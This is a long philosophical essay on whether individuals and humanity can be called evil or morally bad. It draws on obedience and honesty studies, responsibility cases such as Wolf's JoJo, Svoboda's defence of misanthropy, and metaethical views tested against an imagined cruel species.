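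Three imaginary people illustrate the differences. A harmless sadist enjoys other people's suffering but has no inclination to cause it. Russell describes a brooding spree killer who plans and fantasises for a long time and then does all his killing at once. A third man feels pleasure at the sight of pain but wishes he didn't and is horrified at himself.

| What makes a person evil | Harmless sadist | Brooding spree killer | Man horrified by his pleasure |
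|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly doing evil | Not evil | Not evil | Not evil |
| Being disposed to do evil | Not evil | Evil | Not evil |
| Taking pleasure in suffering | Evil | Evil if he enjoys it | Evil |
| Wanting serious harm to others for an unworthy goal | Evil if he wants the suffering he enjoys | Evil | Not evil |

It seems wrong to call the horrified man evil, because he didn't choose the feeling and wants to be rid of it. The encyclopedia compares this to blaming someone for a knee reflex. Pleasure isn't necessary for being evil either, since a driver who kept running people down out of indifference, and felt nothing, would be a good candidate. The harmless sadist is harder to judge. If the worst sort of person has to be dangerous, he isn't one. But if he longs for people to suffer and only lacks the nerve to hurt them, his cowardice doesn't make his character much better.

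An account based on motives therefore handles these cases best. Its critics ask why desires that never hurt anyone should deserve the harshest condemnation. Calder can say that such desires usually lead to harm, or that judgments of character concern a person's psychology, not its effects. Haybron then asks why feelings shouldn't count as well. Perhaps they should when the person welcomes them, which would explain why the horrified man's pleasure doesn't count against him.

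The view that dispositions make a person evil is easier to defend. A murderer stranded alone on an island may eventually stop thinking about hurting anyone. But if he would become cruel again as soon as someone else arrived, isolation has not made him a better person.

Philosophers also disagree about how thoroughly and permanently bad an evil person must be. Haybron thinks such a person has almost no concern for others. On that view, someone who regularly tortured children for fun would not be evil if he also cared about the elderly. Russell thinks evil people are very hard to reform. Calder replies with an example of two people equally inclined to do evil, one set in her ways and the other so capricious that he might change next month. It isn't clear that only the first is evil.

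Hitler counts as evil on nearly all these accounts, because he did evil over many years and plainly wanted to. The accounts differ widely on how many other people are evil, and those that rely on dispositions may include far too many.

### Ordinary people in strange situations

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began recruiting people in and around New Haven for what he called a study of memory and learning. In the first version he published, forty men took part. Each was told to give another man an electric shock whenever the other man made a mistake, and to raise the voltage each time. The machine had thirty switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped responding after 315. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and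 26 of the 40 men continued to 450.

If an evil person is someone disposed to do evil in some circumstances, these results suggest that most people are evil. Russell avoids this conclusion by counting only what people are strongly disposed to do when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressuring them. Milgram's other experiments give his view some support. Almost all volunteers kept the voltage low when they could choose it themselves, and only 4 of 40 continued to the highest voltage after two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on.

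Calder objects that surprising features of our circumstances influence us all the time, so it is hard to tell when Russell's condition holds. He also thinks that most of us could become evil people in a place like Nazi Germany, and that we should take care not to create such places. His view is compatible with Russell's if "could become" means that the place would change what we want.

A more radical response is to doubt that people have characters at all. Its supporters often cite an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per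 cent of those who thought they were just on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

Gilbert Harman, who had earlier defended calling Hitler evil, drew on such studies in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999). He argued that we habitually explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better, and that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. John Doris was more moderate in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepting that people have narrow traits. Someone may be reliably honest in exams, but we can't infer from this that she will be honest about money. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal, and found that honesty in one kind of test correlated only weakly, at about 0.23, with honesty in another.

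Milgram's experiment and Darley and Batson's are weaker evidence for this than Hartshorne and May's. Each observed people in only one situation, so neither could show whether people behave consistently from one situation to another. They do show that we would often be wrong to infer a bad character from a single bad act. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated how strongly the situation had affected behaviour in several classic studies, including these two. The correlations were around 0.4, which is substantial but not much greater than those that critics of character had dismissed as too small to matter.

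Later work has complicated Milgram's result. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry combined 21 versions of the experiment in 2014 and found that 44 per cent of the 740 participants gave the maximum shock. In 2020 Perry and other colleagues reanalysed an unpublished comparison by Milgram's assistant and found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse to go on. Some who obeyed had probably guessed that nobody was being hurt, but more than half of participants later told Milgram that they had fully believed the shocks were real. In Jerry Burger's partial replication of 2009, which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70 per cent of participants were ready to go further, compared with about 83 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version.

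Personality seems to matter too. Laurent Bègue and colleagues ran a version of Milgram's obedience experiment as a fake television game show and measured the contestants' personalities eight months later. More agreeable and conscientious contestants had tended to give stronger shocks. This small study suggests that people may do terrible things partly because of traits that usually make them considerate and reliable.

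### Miller's mixed characters

Character also looks more stable when we consider many actions together. William Fleeson asked people to record how they were behaving several times a day for two or three weeks. Each person's behavior varied enormously from hour to hour, but their average in one week predicted their average in the next very well. Fleeson studied traits such as talkativeness and relied on self-reports, so his results don't show that cruelty is equally stable. But a cruel person may likewise be someone who is cruel unusually often, even if they aren't cruel to everybody.

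Christian Miller argues in *Moral Character* (2013) and later books that most people do have stable traits, but that these are neither virtues nor vices. He calls them mixed traits. For example, someone may want to cheat when she would benefit and also want to think of herself as honest, so she cheats a little when she has an excuse and stops before it becomes embarrassing. In a 2013 study, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting certain numbers. They estimated that about 39 per cent were completely honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. Many of the rest apparently lied for some gain but not the largest.

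Miller's view fits the evidence better than Harman's, because people's behaviour varies in fairly predictable ways. It also allows for evil people, since a few characters may be dreadful even if most are mixed. Hitler's cruelty persisted for decades as his circumstances changed from obscurity to absolute power, which is far better evidence of character than someone's behaviour during an hour in a laboratory.

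### Psychopaths, JoJo and Robert Harris

A stable and terrible character might still not be someone's fault. Psychopaths lack empathy and remorse, and philosophers disagree about whether they know that what they do is wrong. Some think that nobody can really believe an act is wrong and be wholly indifferent to doing it. On their view, psychopaths know at most that other people have a rule against murder. Others think that knowing right from wrong is an intellectual matter, and that psychopaths may be perfectly competent at it.

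In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested whether prisoners with psychopathic traits could recognise moral wrongs. They gave prisoners a list of bad acts and explained that half of them would be wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were about as good as the others at picking out that half. The result suggests that psychopaths can tell which acts other people regard as moral wrongs. It doesn't settle whether they have moral knowledge, since they may have learned what other people call wrong in the way a colour-blind man can learn which fruits other people call red.

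4Columns' *Being Evil*, a review of Russell's book of the same name, quotes him as saying that treating psychopathic killers as "bumbling fools who know not what they do" exaggerates their deficits. The reviewer accuses him of confusing the doer with the deed. But Russell's remark seems fair about what such killers know, since one who hides the body knows a good deal about what he has done, even if he doesn't care.

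Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes JoJo, the son of a ruthless dictator. JoJo spends much of his childhood at his father's side, grows up to share his values, and has innocent people tortured just as his father did. He does what he wants to do and approves of wanting it. But Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that torture is wrong. She compares him to someone who can't see the world as it is because of psychosis.

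JoJo is easier to excuse if we accept Wolf's claim that he is unable to see that his actions are wrong. But real children of tyrants sometimes reject what their parents taught them, and a man who hears people scream every day has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. When David Faraci and David Shoemaker described JoJo to members of the public, people blamed him somewhat less than a man with an ordinary upbringing, but they still blamed him. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for someone who deliberately stays ignorant, such as an official who never asks why the trains come back empty.

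Gary Watson, writing in the same year as Wolf, discussed a real murderer, Robert Harris. In 1978 Harris shot two sixteen-year-old boys in California to take their car for a bank robbery, and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. According to his family, he had been an affectionate child until his mother's abuse and harsh treatment in corrections facilities changed him. Watson thinks this history leaves us ambivalent. We still hate what Harris became, but we also pity the child he was, and we may suspect we would have turned out no better.

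Watson also noticed a paradox. Blaming someone partly means making a moral demand of him, which seems pointless if he has rejected morality altogether. Yet it would be odd if people could escape blame just by becoming bad enough. One solution is that blame can be justified even if the person blamed will never listen, just as we can be justified in blaming the dead.

Watson later distinguished two kinds of responsibility, a distinction that helps show how someone might be evil without being blameworthy. An act can reflect on a person because it expresses what he values, even if it would be unfair to make him suffer for it. JoJo's cruelty belongs to him in a way that the horrified man's pleasure does not, because JoJo endorses it. We can therefore despise JoJo's character while doubting that he deserves punishment.

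Whether this makes JoJo evil depends on what makes someone an evil person. Philosophers who write about evil agree that people do evil only when they are responsible for the act. If an evil person is someone disposed to do evil, and Wolf is right that JoJo is not responsible for the torture he orders, then he isn't evil, though he is if malicious motives are enough. Harman and Street could accept that second judgment, since both allow us to condemn people who had no reason of their own to act differently. But anyone who uses "evil" to mean that a person deserves the worst treatment should probably not apply it to JoJo.

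### Which of the four claims are in doubt?

Evil-scepticism challenges the claim "Hitler was evil" and the narrow reading of "human beings are evil by nature". Evil-sceptics can still claim that most people, or humanity as a whole, are morally bad, because they still use the word "bad".

Doubts about character most weaken the claim that most people are morally bad. If Harman is right, most people do not have bad characters, and if Miller is right, most have characters that are partly good. Someone could still claim only that most people often act badly, but she would need evidence about their everyday conduct. These doubts matter less to the verdict on humanity as a whole, because people of mixed character can do enormous harm together. The doubts may even support a low view of human nature, since ordinary people's willingness to torture a stranger when a scientist tells them to is a serious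 weakness. But this weakness is not malice, and the same people refuse in other situations.

Problems about responsibility hardly affect the verdict on Hitler, who had nothing like JoJo's upbringing and had every opportunity to learn what he was doing. They are much harder for anyone who blames human beings for being evil by nature, because JoJo's father could have raised him differently, but nobody could have given the species a different nature.

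## From human conduct to a verdict on humanity

Most people who condemn humanity cite what people have done rather than a human nature that nobody chose. A few philosophers have recently argued that this record is bad enough to justify misanthropy, which they define as the judgment that humankind is morally bad. Misanthropes in this sense need not hate anyone and can include themselves in the judgment.

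Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, asks us to imagine a distant planet where an intelligent species is wiping out the other species. Its members understand what they are doing and could stop without great hardship. But the powerful ones prefer short-term gains, and most of the rest don't much care. Svoboda thinks we would judge this species very harshly and should judge ourselves the same way. If the species were more like rodents, we would regret what was happening but wouldn't blame them.

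He takes his standard from what he calls common-sense morality. Murder is wrong, helping people is praiseworthy, nobody should break a promise without good reason, and we should judge ourselves as we judge others. He avoids ethical theories because they are all controversial, and because they mostly agree with common sense about particular cases. He also declines to take sides in metaethics. His argument runs roughly as follows:

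1. Human beings have committed many atrocities and are still committing them.
2. A great many people have carried out these atrocities or made them possible.
3. Many people are not serious about being moral.
4. Many people have good features, but their bad features matter more.
5. So human beings in general are morally bad.

The argument is inductive, so its premises are meant to make the conclusion likely, not certain. To support the first premise, Svoboda cites genocides, slavery, forced labour in the Congo under Leopold II, and the destruction of other species. He also counts the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as terrorism, but readers who disagree can exclude them and still have many examples.

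Farm animals matter most for the second premise, because ordinary people pay for what happens to them. Animals may not have rights under common-sense morality, but nearly everyone condemns a man who beats his dog. Farmers send billions of animals to slaughter every year, many after a life of confinement and pain. Svoboda thinks they do so largely because people enjoy cheap meat. He argues that if hurting one pet for no good reason is wrong, hurting billions of animals for a trivial pleasure must be far worse.

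Svoboda's evidence for the third premise is mostly about hypocrisy, such as condemning an enemy's invasion while excusing one's own country's. He also asks his students what they would do with the ring in Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible. Virtually all answer anonymously that they would steal or deceive people, though none has yet mentioned murder. He admits that this is weak evidence.

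It is hard for a misanthrope to rely on common sense, because it includes a rough standard of decency that most people meet. Svoboda dismisses this as conventional wisdom that hardly anyone examines. But if he trusts common sense about which acts are wrong, he needs a reason not to trust it about which people are bad. His best reason is probably that people judge inconsistently. They would despise a man who paid someone to keep dogs in crates too small to turn round in, but not a man who buys pork from pigs kept that way. Someone who noticed this might decide that both men are bad, or that paying for cruelty one never sees is wrong but doesn't make someone a bad person.

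### Humankind or human beings?

Svoboda sometimes says he is judging the species collectively and sometimes that ordinary people are bad. David Cooper, whose *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) revived the subject, more consistently judges humanity collectively. Halwani's *Virtuous Misanthropes* (2024) lists the six clusters of human failings that Cooper identifies: hatred, loutishness, mindlessness, bad faith, vanity and greed. Cooper thinks animals generally lack these vices, so we compare badly with them. But animals also lack most of our virtues, so the comparison favours them only if vices count for more than virtues.

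A person can condemn humanity as a whole and still admire individuals. Jonathan Swift said that he hated "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, follows Cooper and defines misanthropy as systematic "condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". The phrase "as it has come to be" means that the condemnation is of the way people now live. Kidd thinks a misanthrope needs no theory of human nature and so could accept that human beings are not evil by nature.

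This is also his answer to the historian Rutger Bregman, who argues in *Humankind* (2020) that people are friendly and cooperative deep down. Bregman claims that most soldiers in battle have been reluctant to shoot at the enemy. In *Why Misanthropy?* (Kidd and Morgan, 2023), Kidd replies that armies have worked hard to overcome this reluctance, with weapons that kill from a distance and propaganda that portrays the enemy as vermin. If he is right, the reluctance is evidence about human nature, but it did not protect the people whom soldiers learned to kill.

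Kidd sees that a list of vices is not enough to condemn humanity. A critic can blame the failings on a few monsters or on extreme conditions such as civil war, which Kidd calls a confinement strategy. The misanthrope therefore has to show that the failings occur nearly everywhere and are part of ordinary human life. This is a good requirement, but it is easier to meet than it sounds, since envy and affection both occur nearly everywhere.

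The philosopher David Benatar makes a simpler argument, based on harm. In "The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-Natalism" (2015), he claims that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of suffering and death. Because humans are such a species, he concludes, we have a presumptive duty not to have children. This argument doesn't require anyone to be morally bad, so it would apply equally to Svoboda's rodents if somebody were breeding them.

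Svoboda has to show more than harm, but he denies that he has to show people are ultimately responsible for their characters. In his view, people who commit genocide out of hatred are morally bad even if they could never have turned out differently. That is reasonable, and it fits the idea that a cruel act can reflect badly on someone even if it would be unfair to punish them. But most of the harm on his list does not come from hatred. A motorist who adds to climate change usually wants only to get to work, and it is much less clear what her driving shows about her character.

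### One murder and five lives saved

One objection is that human beings are morally mixed rather than good or bad. Some have run death camps, while others have hidden the victims or nursed strangers through epidemics. Svoboda replies that, other things being equal, something morally bad counts for significantly more than something morally good (the Asymmetry Thesis).

In Svoboda's main example, a woman has murdered one person and saved five others, and all six lives were of equal value. She has done more good than harm, yet we judge her mainly as a murderer. He finds the same pattern outside morality. If someone slashes a painting but leaves 95 per cent of it untouched, the painting loses much more than 5 per cent of its value.

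The painting example supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. A slashed Rembrandt is still a masterpiece, though a damaged one, so a flaw can count for more than its size suggests without settling our judgment of the whole. The murder does seem to settle our judgment of the woman, but this may be because murder is so serious. If a nurse had saved five lives and told one selfish lie, nobody would call her a bad person. Perhaps a few kinds of grave wrong disqualify people from being good, while other wrongs count about as much as good deeds of similar size. That would explain our reaction to the murderer without giving us a reason to condemn most people, who never do anything so grave.

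The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston suggested another explanation in the 1980s. They argued that we often learn more about someone from bad acts than from good ones, because dishonest people frequently behave honestly but honest people seldom steal. On this account, a murder matters so much partly because hardly anyone commits one. We would then learn much less about a person from the common wrongs on which Svoboda's case against ordinary people depends.

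His example is also about one person, whereas humanity is billions of people. Suppose five firefighters in a town each save a life, and a sixth resident commits a murder. The murderer can't excuse himself by pointing to the firefighters, but his crime doesn't count against them either. We would say the town has five brave people and one murderer, not that it is a bad town. Svoboda could reply that more than one person in six commits the wrongs he has in mind. But then his case depends on how many people commit them, and we can't learn that from the Asymmetry Thesis.

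The choice of weight also makes an enormous difference. Svoboda doubts that anyone can measure good and bad, but some invented numbers show what is at stake. Imagine a village of 100 people in which we can count units of good and harm:

| Number of villagers | Good done by each | Harm done by each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 |

Suppose a villager is bad if the harm she has done, multiplied by some weight, is greater than the good. We can judge the village the same way, using the villagers' total good (1,060) and total harm (295).

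| Weight given to harm | Bad villagers | Weighted harm against 1,060 units of good | Village as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 295 | Good |
| 3 | 30 | 885 | Good |
| 4 | 30 | 1,180 | Bad |
| 6 | 80 | 1,770 | Bad |
| 21 | 100 | 6,195 | Bad |

The villagers behave the same way in every row. At a weight of 4, the village is bad even though 70 of its residents are good, because the worst five have done about a third of the harm. "Humanity as a whole is morally bad" could therefore be true while "most people are morally bad" is false. Most of the villagers count as bad only at a weight above 5.

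Svoboda's murder example also requires a weight above 5, but only for murder. To condemn the villagers, he would need to give similar weight to small wrongs, and common sense doesn't support that. On the common-sense view, one murder outweighs five rescues and one lie does not, but common sense is not settled on cases such as a lifetime of eating factory-farmed chicken.

Halwani offers the misanthrope another way to discount human goodness. He notes that much of it is a response to human failure, as when people comfort the victims of injustice. Our opinion of humanity might fall because people need so much comforting. But those who comfort the victims often did not cause the injustice, and a firefighter deserves as much credit for putting out a fire set by an arsonist as for putting out one started by lightning.

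### Blaming the system

Svoboda argues that we can blame humanity as well as the systems many people would rather blame, such as capitalism, racism or religious fanaticism, because human beings create these systems and keep them going. He also points out that people have committed atrocities under many political, economic and religious arrangements. If one system were to blame, the atrocities should have stopped where people replaced it.

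The first reply does not examine carefully enough who "us" includes. Slaves did not create slavery, and Svoboda says that exploited workers did not choose their condition. He answers that he is judging the species, not individuals. But if the verdict covers a system's victims only because they are human, it does not describe how they behaved.

The second reply shows that no single system explains everything, but systems can still matter a great deal. The murder rate in the most violent countries is around a hundred times the rate in Japan, and people in those countries are presumably not a hundred times worse by nature. If changes in laws, policing and wealth can prevent most murders, much of the evidence against humanity is evidence about the conditions in which people live.

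A misanthrope can accept this and still think that bad conditions make bad people. *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2023) describes how this might happen. A company can discourage honesty by punishing whistle-blowers, reward greed with promotions, and call ruthlessness leadership. Employees may then lose virtues or acquire vices. Kidd's account seems plausible, and it makes "the system is to blame" a poor defence of people the system has already corrupted, although it also implies that they might have been decent elsewhere.

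Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, goes further in separating humanity from its members. She draws on Claudia Card's view that an institution is evil when its normal operation foreseeably causes intolerable harm without any excuse. Such an institution can survive for generations without any malicious employees, because each person has little power to change it. Norlock thinks some negative judgment of humanity is appropriate here, although it may not reduce to judgments of particular people. This is the best way to defend the claim that humanity as a whole is morally bad, but it means we can't infer anything about a particular person from that claim.

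### How many humans are bad?

"Humans are bad" is what linguists call a generic, a sentence that describes a group without a word such as "all" or "most". It is hard to say how many members of a group must fit the description for a generic to be true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only adult females do, while "Ducks are female" is false even though at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs.

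In "Generics: Cognition and Acquisition" (2008), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie noted that most people accept the generic "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does. She explained that we generalise very readily from a few cases when the property is dangerous, since being slow to do so could be fatal. In later work she argued that the same habit contributes to prejudice, as when a few members of a religious or ethnic group commit murder and people conclude that the group is violent.

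If "humans are bad" works like the sentence about mosquitoes, a few thousand torturers might be enough to make people accept it, but hearers are likely to think it describes far more people than that. In 2010 Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman invented animals with names such as "lorches" and told some people what percentage of them had a feature such as purple feathers. These people often accepted the generic "lorches have purple feathers" when far from all lorches had them. People who were told only the generic assumed that nearly all lorches did. A misanthrope can therefore defend "humans are bad" with evidence about a minority and leave an audience believing it about nearly everyone.

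Svoboda's argument can lead readers into this mistake because its second, third and fourth premises are about "many" people, but its conclusion is about human beings in general. Eight hundred million people would count as "many", but they are only about a tenth of humanity.

Leslie's account also sets two conditions that "humans are bad" may not meet. First, the members of the group that lack the striking property must be disposed to have it, as an uninfected mosquito could easily pick up the virus. Second, those members must simply lack the property, without having an equally notable alternative. Uninfected mosquitoes meet this second condition, but humans may not, because people who don't torture strangers sometimes rescue them.

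Svoboda thinks that ordinary people meet the first condition. He quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who suspects that most people would commit murder if it became profitable and socially acceptable. Milgram's obedience experiments lend this some support, though many of his volunteers refused. Huemer exaggerates when he adds, "No moral test is too easy for the average person to fail it," but we can at least find out how people do on an easy test.

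### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, gave more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to people in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant walked into a bank, hotel, museum, post office or other public building, handed a wallet to an employee, said he had found it in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left. The wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held the equivalent of about $13. The researchers waited to see who would contact the owner.

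Employees were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained money, the opposite of what we would expect if people were honest only when it pays. The University of Michigan reports that 40 per cent did so when the wallet had no money, compared with 51 per cent when it held the small sum. The pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, and the rate rose to 72 per cent. Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that this was "a very clear, robust finding".

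Cohn thinks people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a quick profit, and keeping a full wallet feels more like theft than ignoring an empty one. A Kantian might say that protecting one's self-image is not a moral motive, but it would be odd to care about being an honest person without caring about honesty at all. According to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, employees in some of the countries were more likely to get in touch when the wallet contained a key. Since the key was worthless to everyone but the owner, this suggests that they were also thinking about the owner.

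The experiment has important limits. The employees were at work, where keeping a wallet might cost them their jobs. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that they had also just met someone who had apparently found the wallet and decided not to keep it, and his example may have influenced them. Returning a wallet took only an email, and about half the employees who received the small sum didn't send one. They weren't necessarily thieves, since some may have been busy or waiting for the owner to come in. When other researchers repeated the experiment in China, which had one of the lowest rates, few employees sent an email, but the researchers recovered most of the wallets when they went back for them. The study is therefore much better evidence of how temptation affects people than of how many are honest.

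People seem to be too cynical about temptation. When Cohn and his colleagues described the experiment to members of the public and to academic economists, both groups wrongly expected employees to be less likely to report wallets containing more money, as the University of Zurich notes. But the public were far too optimistic about the empty wallets, expecting employees to report about 73 per cent of them.

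The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) makes the broader claim that people are too pessimistic about the kindness of their communities. The evidence on expectations comes from a 2019 worldwide poll that asked people how likely they were to get back a lost wallet if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre (2025) at Oxford, wallets are returned around twice as often as people expect.

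That figure needs caution because the poll asked about neighbours, strangers and the police, while the experiment tested employees at a counter. Also, if 30 per cent of people think they would probably get a wallet back, it doesn't follow that people expect 30 per cent of lost wallets to be returned. The ranking of countries is more informative. More wallets were returned in countries where people expected more returns, so people apparently know roughly how their own country compares with others, even if they underestimate it.

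A misanthrope can accept all this evidence, because a clerk who emails a stranger about a lost wallet may also eat factory-farmed chicken and vote to turn away refugees. The returned wallets count against Svoboda's third premise, since they suggest that many people take honesty seriously even when it means giving something up. They also cast doubt on a cynic's impressions of other people. But they don't affect the evidence about atrocities, and it would take a great many such honest acts to outweigh one genocide.

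### Who can use Svoboda's standard?

Svoboda thinks he can set metaethics aside because nearly every theory distinguishes what is morally right from what somebody thinks is right. He is careful about this distinction himself, but he describes common-sense morality as a collection of judgments that people tend to make, and he needs those judgments to be correct, not just popular.

Moral realists can supply what is missing by treating common sense as evidence of objective moral facts. They can also say that there is a right weight to give to wrongs, even if nobody knows what it is. But if evolution made us quick to notice danger and slow to forgive it, realists should check our sense that bad outweighs good before relying on it. The correct verdict on humanity may be more or less favorable than common sense suggests.

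Subjectivists and relativists can use shared attitudes as the standard without asking whether anything objective lies behind them. Svoboda argues that every society condemns murder and theft, and a survey of 60 societies by Curry and his colleagues gives him some support. But the values it found were mostly about cooperation among people, and Svoboda's best evidence against ordinary people is about how they treat animals. On Harman's view, moral demands come from an agreement, and chickens are not parties to it. We could still agree among ourselves to treat them well, but it is hard to argue that most of us have agreed to that.

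Shared attitudes are also unlikely to settle how much wrongs should count, and even Firth's ideal observers might disagree. Kantians don't have this problem, because Kant doesn't weigh good deeds against bad ones, and he thought that everyone puts self-love first. But his standard is much stricter than common sense, so someone who adopts it loses Svoboda's reason for expecting everyone to accept the argument.

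An expressivist can condemn humanity in Svoboda's words and call the condemnation true in Blackburn's sense. She would treat a dispute over how much weight to give wrongs as a disagreement in attitude.

Error theorists reject the conclusion, and Svoboda admits that he can't refute them. He replies that hardly anyone rejects morality in practice, and that most error theorists want to keep moral talk in some form. Both points are correct, but neither shows that moral claims are true. He could make the weaker claim that human beings are bad by the standards most of them profess. Mackie could accept this, just as he accepts that judges at a sheepdog trial can correctly apply agreed standards. But the misanthrope would then be criticizing people for failing to meet the standards they profess, and those who professed less demanding standards would be judged less harshly for the same conduct.

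## Whether a whole species could fail its own standard

Anyone who criticises human beings for failing the standards they profess is judging them by standards that human beings hold. Everybody can fail some of the standards that people set, as a whole class may fail an exam that is too hard. But if all English speakers began to pronounce a word in a new way, they would not be mispronouncing it, because common usage makes a pronunciation correct. Realists think everyone could be wrong about morality, as a class can be wrong in an exam. Subjectivists seem to make morality more like pronunciation.

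The accusation that all human beings are evil can also mean two things. One is that people act against their own values, like a man who believes in keeping promises but breaks them whenever it suits him. The other is that people's values are themselves bad, as Karl's are. Subjectivists can easily accuse the whole species of hypocrisy or weakness, but they have trouble accusing it of having bad values.

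### Failing our own values

On Lewis's account, people value what they want to want, so a smoker can value giving up cigarettes while still smoking. A whole species could likewise value kindness and still be unkind. Svoboda thinks that people often do things that are wrong "by our own lights". Liars, in his view, seldom reject the rule against lying. They make excuses, give in guiltily, claim to be exceptions or don't care. Defenders of American slavery searched the Bible and pseudoscience for justifications, and Svoboda argues that they would not have needed any if slavery had not been obviously wrong. People who hunted for food felt no need to write such defences. The search for justifications is good evidence of a bad conscience, though some of slavery's defenders may only have been answering abolitionists.

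Another of Svoboda's examples is harder to interpret. He reports that many of his students feel some disgust when they learn what happens on factory farms, but almost all of them go on buying the products. They may value the welfare of chickens and fail to act on it, or they may never have valued it much. In the second case, their shopping fits their values, so a subjectivist who judges them by those values has little basis for calling them hypocrites and cannot say they have done anything very bad.

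It follows that a species cannot fail its own values completely. If human beings never felt inclined to be kind, never praised kindness and were never ashamed of cruelty, a subjectivist would have no grounds for saying that they valued kindness.

The values must also be severe enough to support the verdict. A man who believes in punctuality and is always late fails his own standard, but lateness isn't evil by that standard. For a subjectivist, "all human beings are evil" is true only if every human being does or is something that is evil by human values. By most people's values, ordinary selfishness is excusable, so a subjectivist can more plausibly say that everyone is weak or hypocritical.

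### A species that approves of cruelty

Svoboda's imaginary aliens ruin their planet out of greed and indifference. Suppose another species, the Varn, is cruel on principle. The Varn torment the weakest among them for amusement, teach their children to do it well, and feel guilty if they stop early out of laziness. They know exactly how much it hurts. The victims hate the pain but admire the practice, and would join in if they were stronger. Like Street's Caligula, the Varn would all keep their views even if they had more information or thought more clearly.

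The Varn live up to their values, so they aren't hypocrites. If they are evil, it is because their values are bad. Whether relativists can call the Varn evil depends on whose attitudes count. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, distinguishes accounts on which an act is wrong if the agent's society would disapprove of it from accounts on which it is wrong if the speaker's society would. The table applies these and the other main views to the Varn.

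| Position | A Varn says "We are good" | A human being says "The Varn are evil" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | False, if cruelty is objectively bad | True, on the same condition |
| Aristotelian naturalism | Perhaps true, if cruelty has a function in the Varn way of life | Not true in that case, because the human standard doesn't apply to them |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | False, because acting for reasons commits them to valuing their victims | True, if her argument works |
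| Relativism about the agent's society | True | False |
| Relativism about the speaker's society | True | True |
| Ideal observer theory | False, if a normal observer has human sympathies | True, on the same condition |
| Expressivism | Expresses approval, and the Varn can call it true | Expresses condemnation, and we can call it true |
| Error theory | Untrue | Untrue |

Relativism about the agent's society gives the strangest answer, since it makes the Varn good whoever is speaking. Vallentyne thinks it crazy to say that torture for fun is permissible wherever people approve of it, but he points out that the theory is less absurd when we want to assess people from their own point of view, as we sometimes do. From that point of view, a conscientious Varn is doing its best. He also mentions a possible repair, asking how the agent's society would respond if its members were informed, rational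 and benevolent. This would condemn the Varn, but only because we have replaced their attitude to suffering with ours.

Another option is to deny that the Varn have a morality. *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (Koons 2003) considers an alien race whose feelings differ greatly from ours, and suggests we might decide it was practising "schmorality" instead. We and the aliens would then be talking about different things, so we could not disagree about morality. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would probably agree that the Varn lack moral concepts, since they think anyone who sees nothing wrong with killing for fun has an imperfect grasp of "wrong". This may be a good reason not to translate the Varn's word as "good", but their victims suffer just as much whatever the translation, so we still need to know what standard we can condemn the Varn by.

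### Fixing the standard to the values we have

A subjectivist who uses the speaker's attitudes as the standard can condemn the Varn. It is harder to say what would follow if human beings became like them. Koons quotes Lewis's admission that psychology is contingent and that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". It seems wrong to say that petty sleaze would then have been good.

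The usual solution is to fix the standard to the values we actually have. Suppose a kingdom measures cloth by the length of the king's arm. If the unit is the current king's arm, it changes with each new king. If the unit is the first king's arm, a later king's arm can be shorter than the unit. Philosophers call this second unit rigid, because it refers to the same length no matter who is king. Similarly, "bad" might mean whatever we would condemn, given the dispositions we have now. Torture would then still be bad even if a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of it tomorrow, as in one of Vallentyne's examples, and we can truly say today that those people would be depraved.

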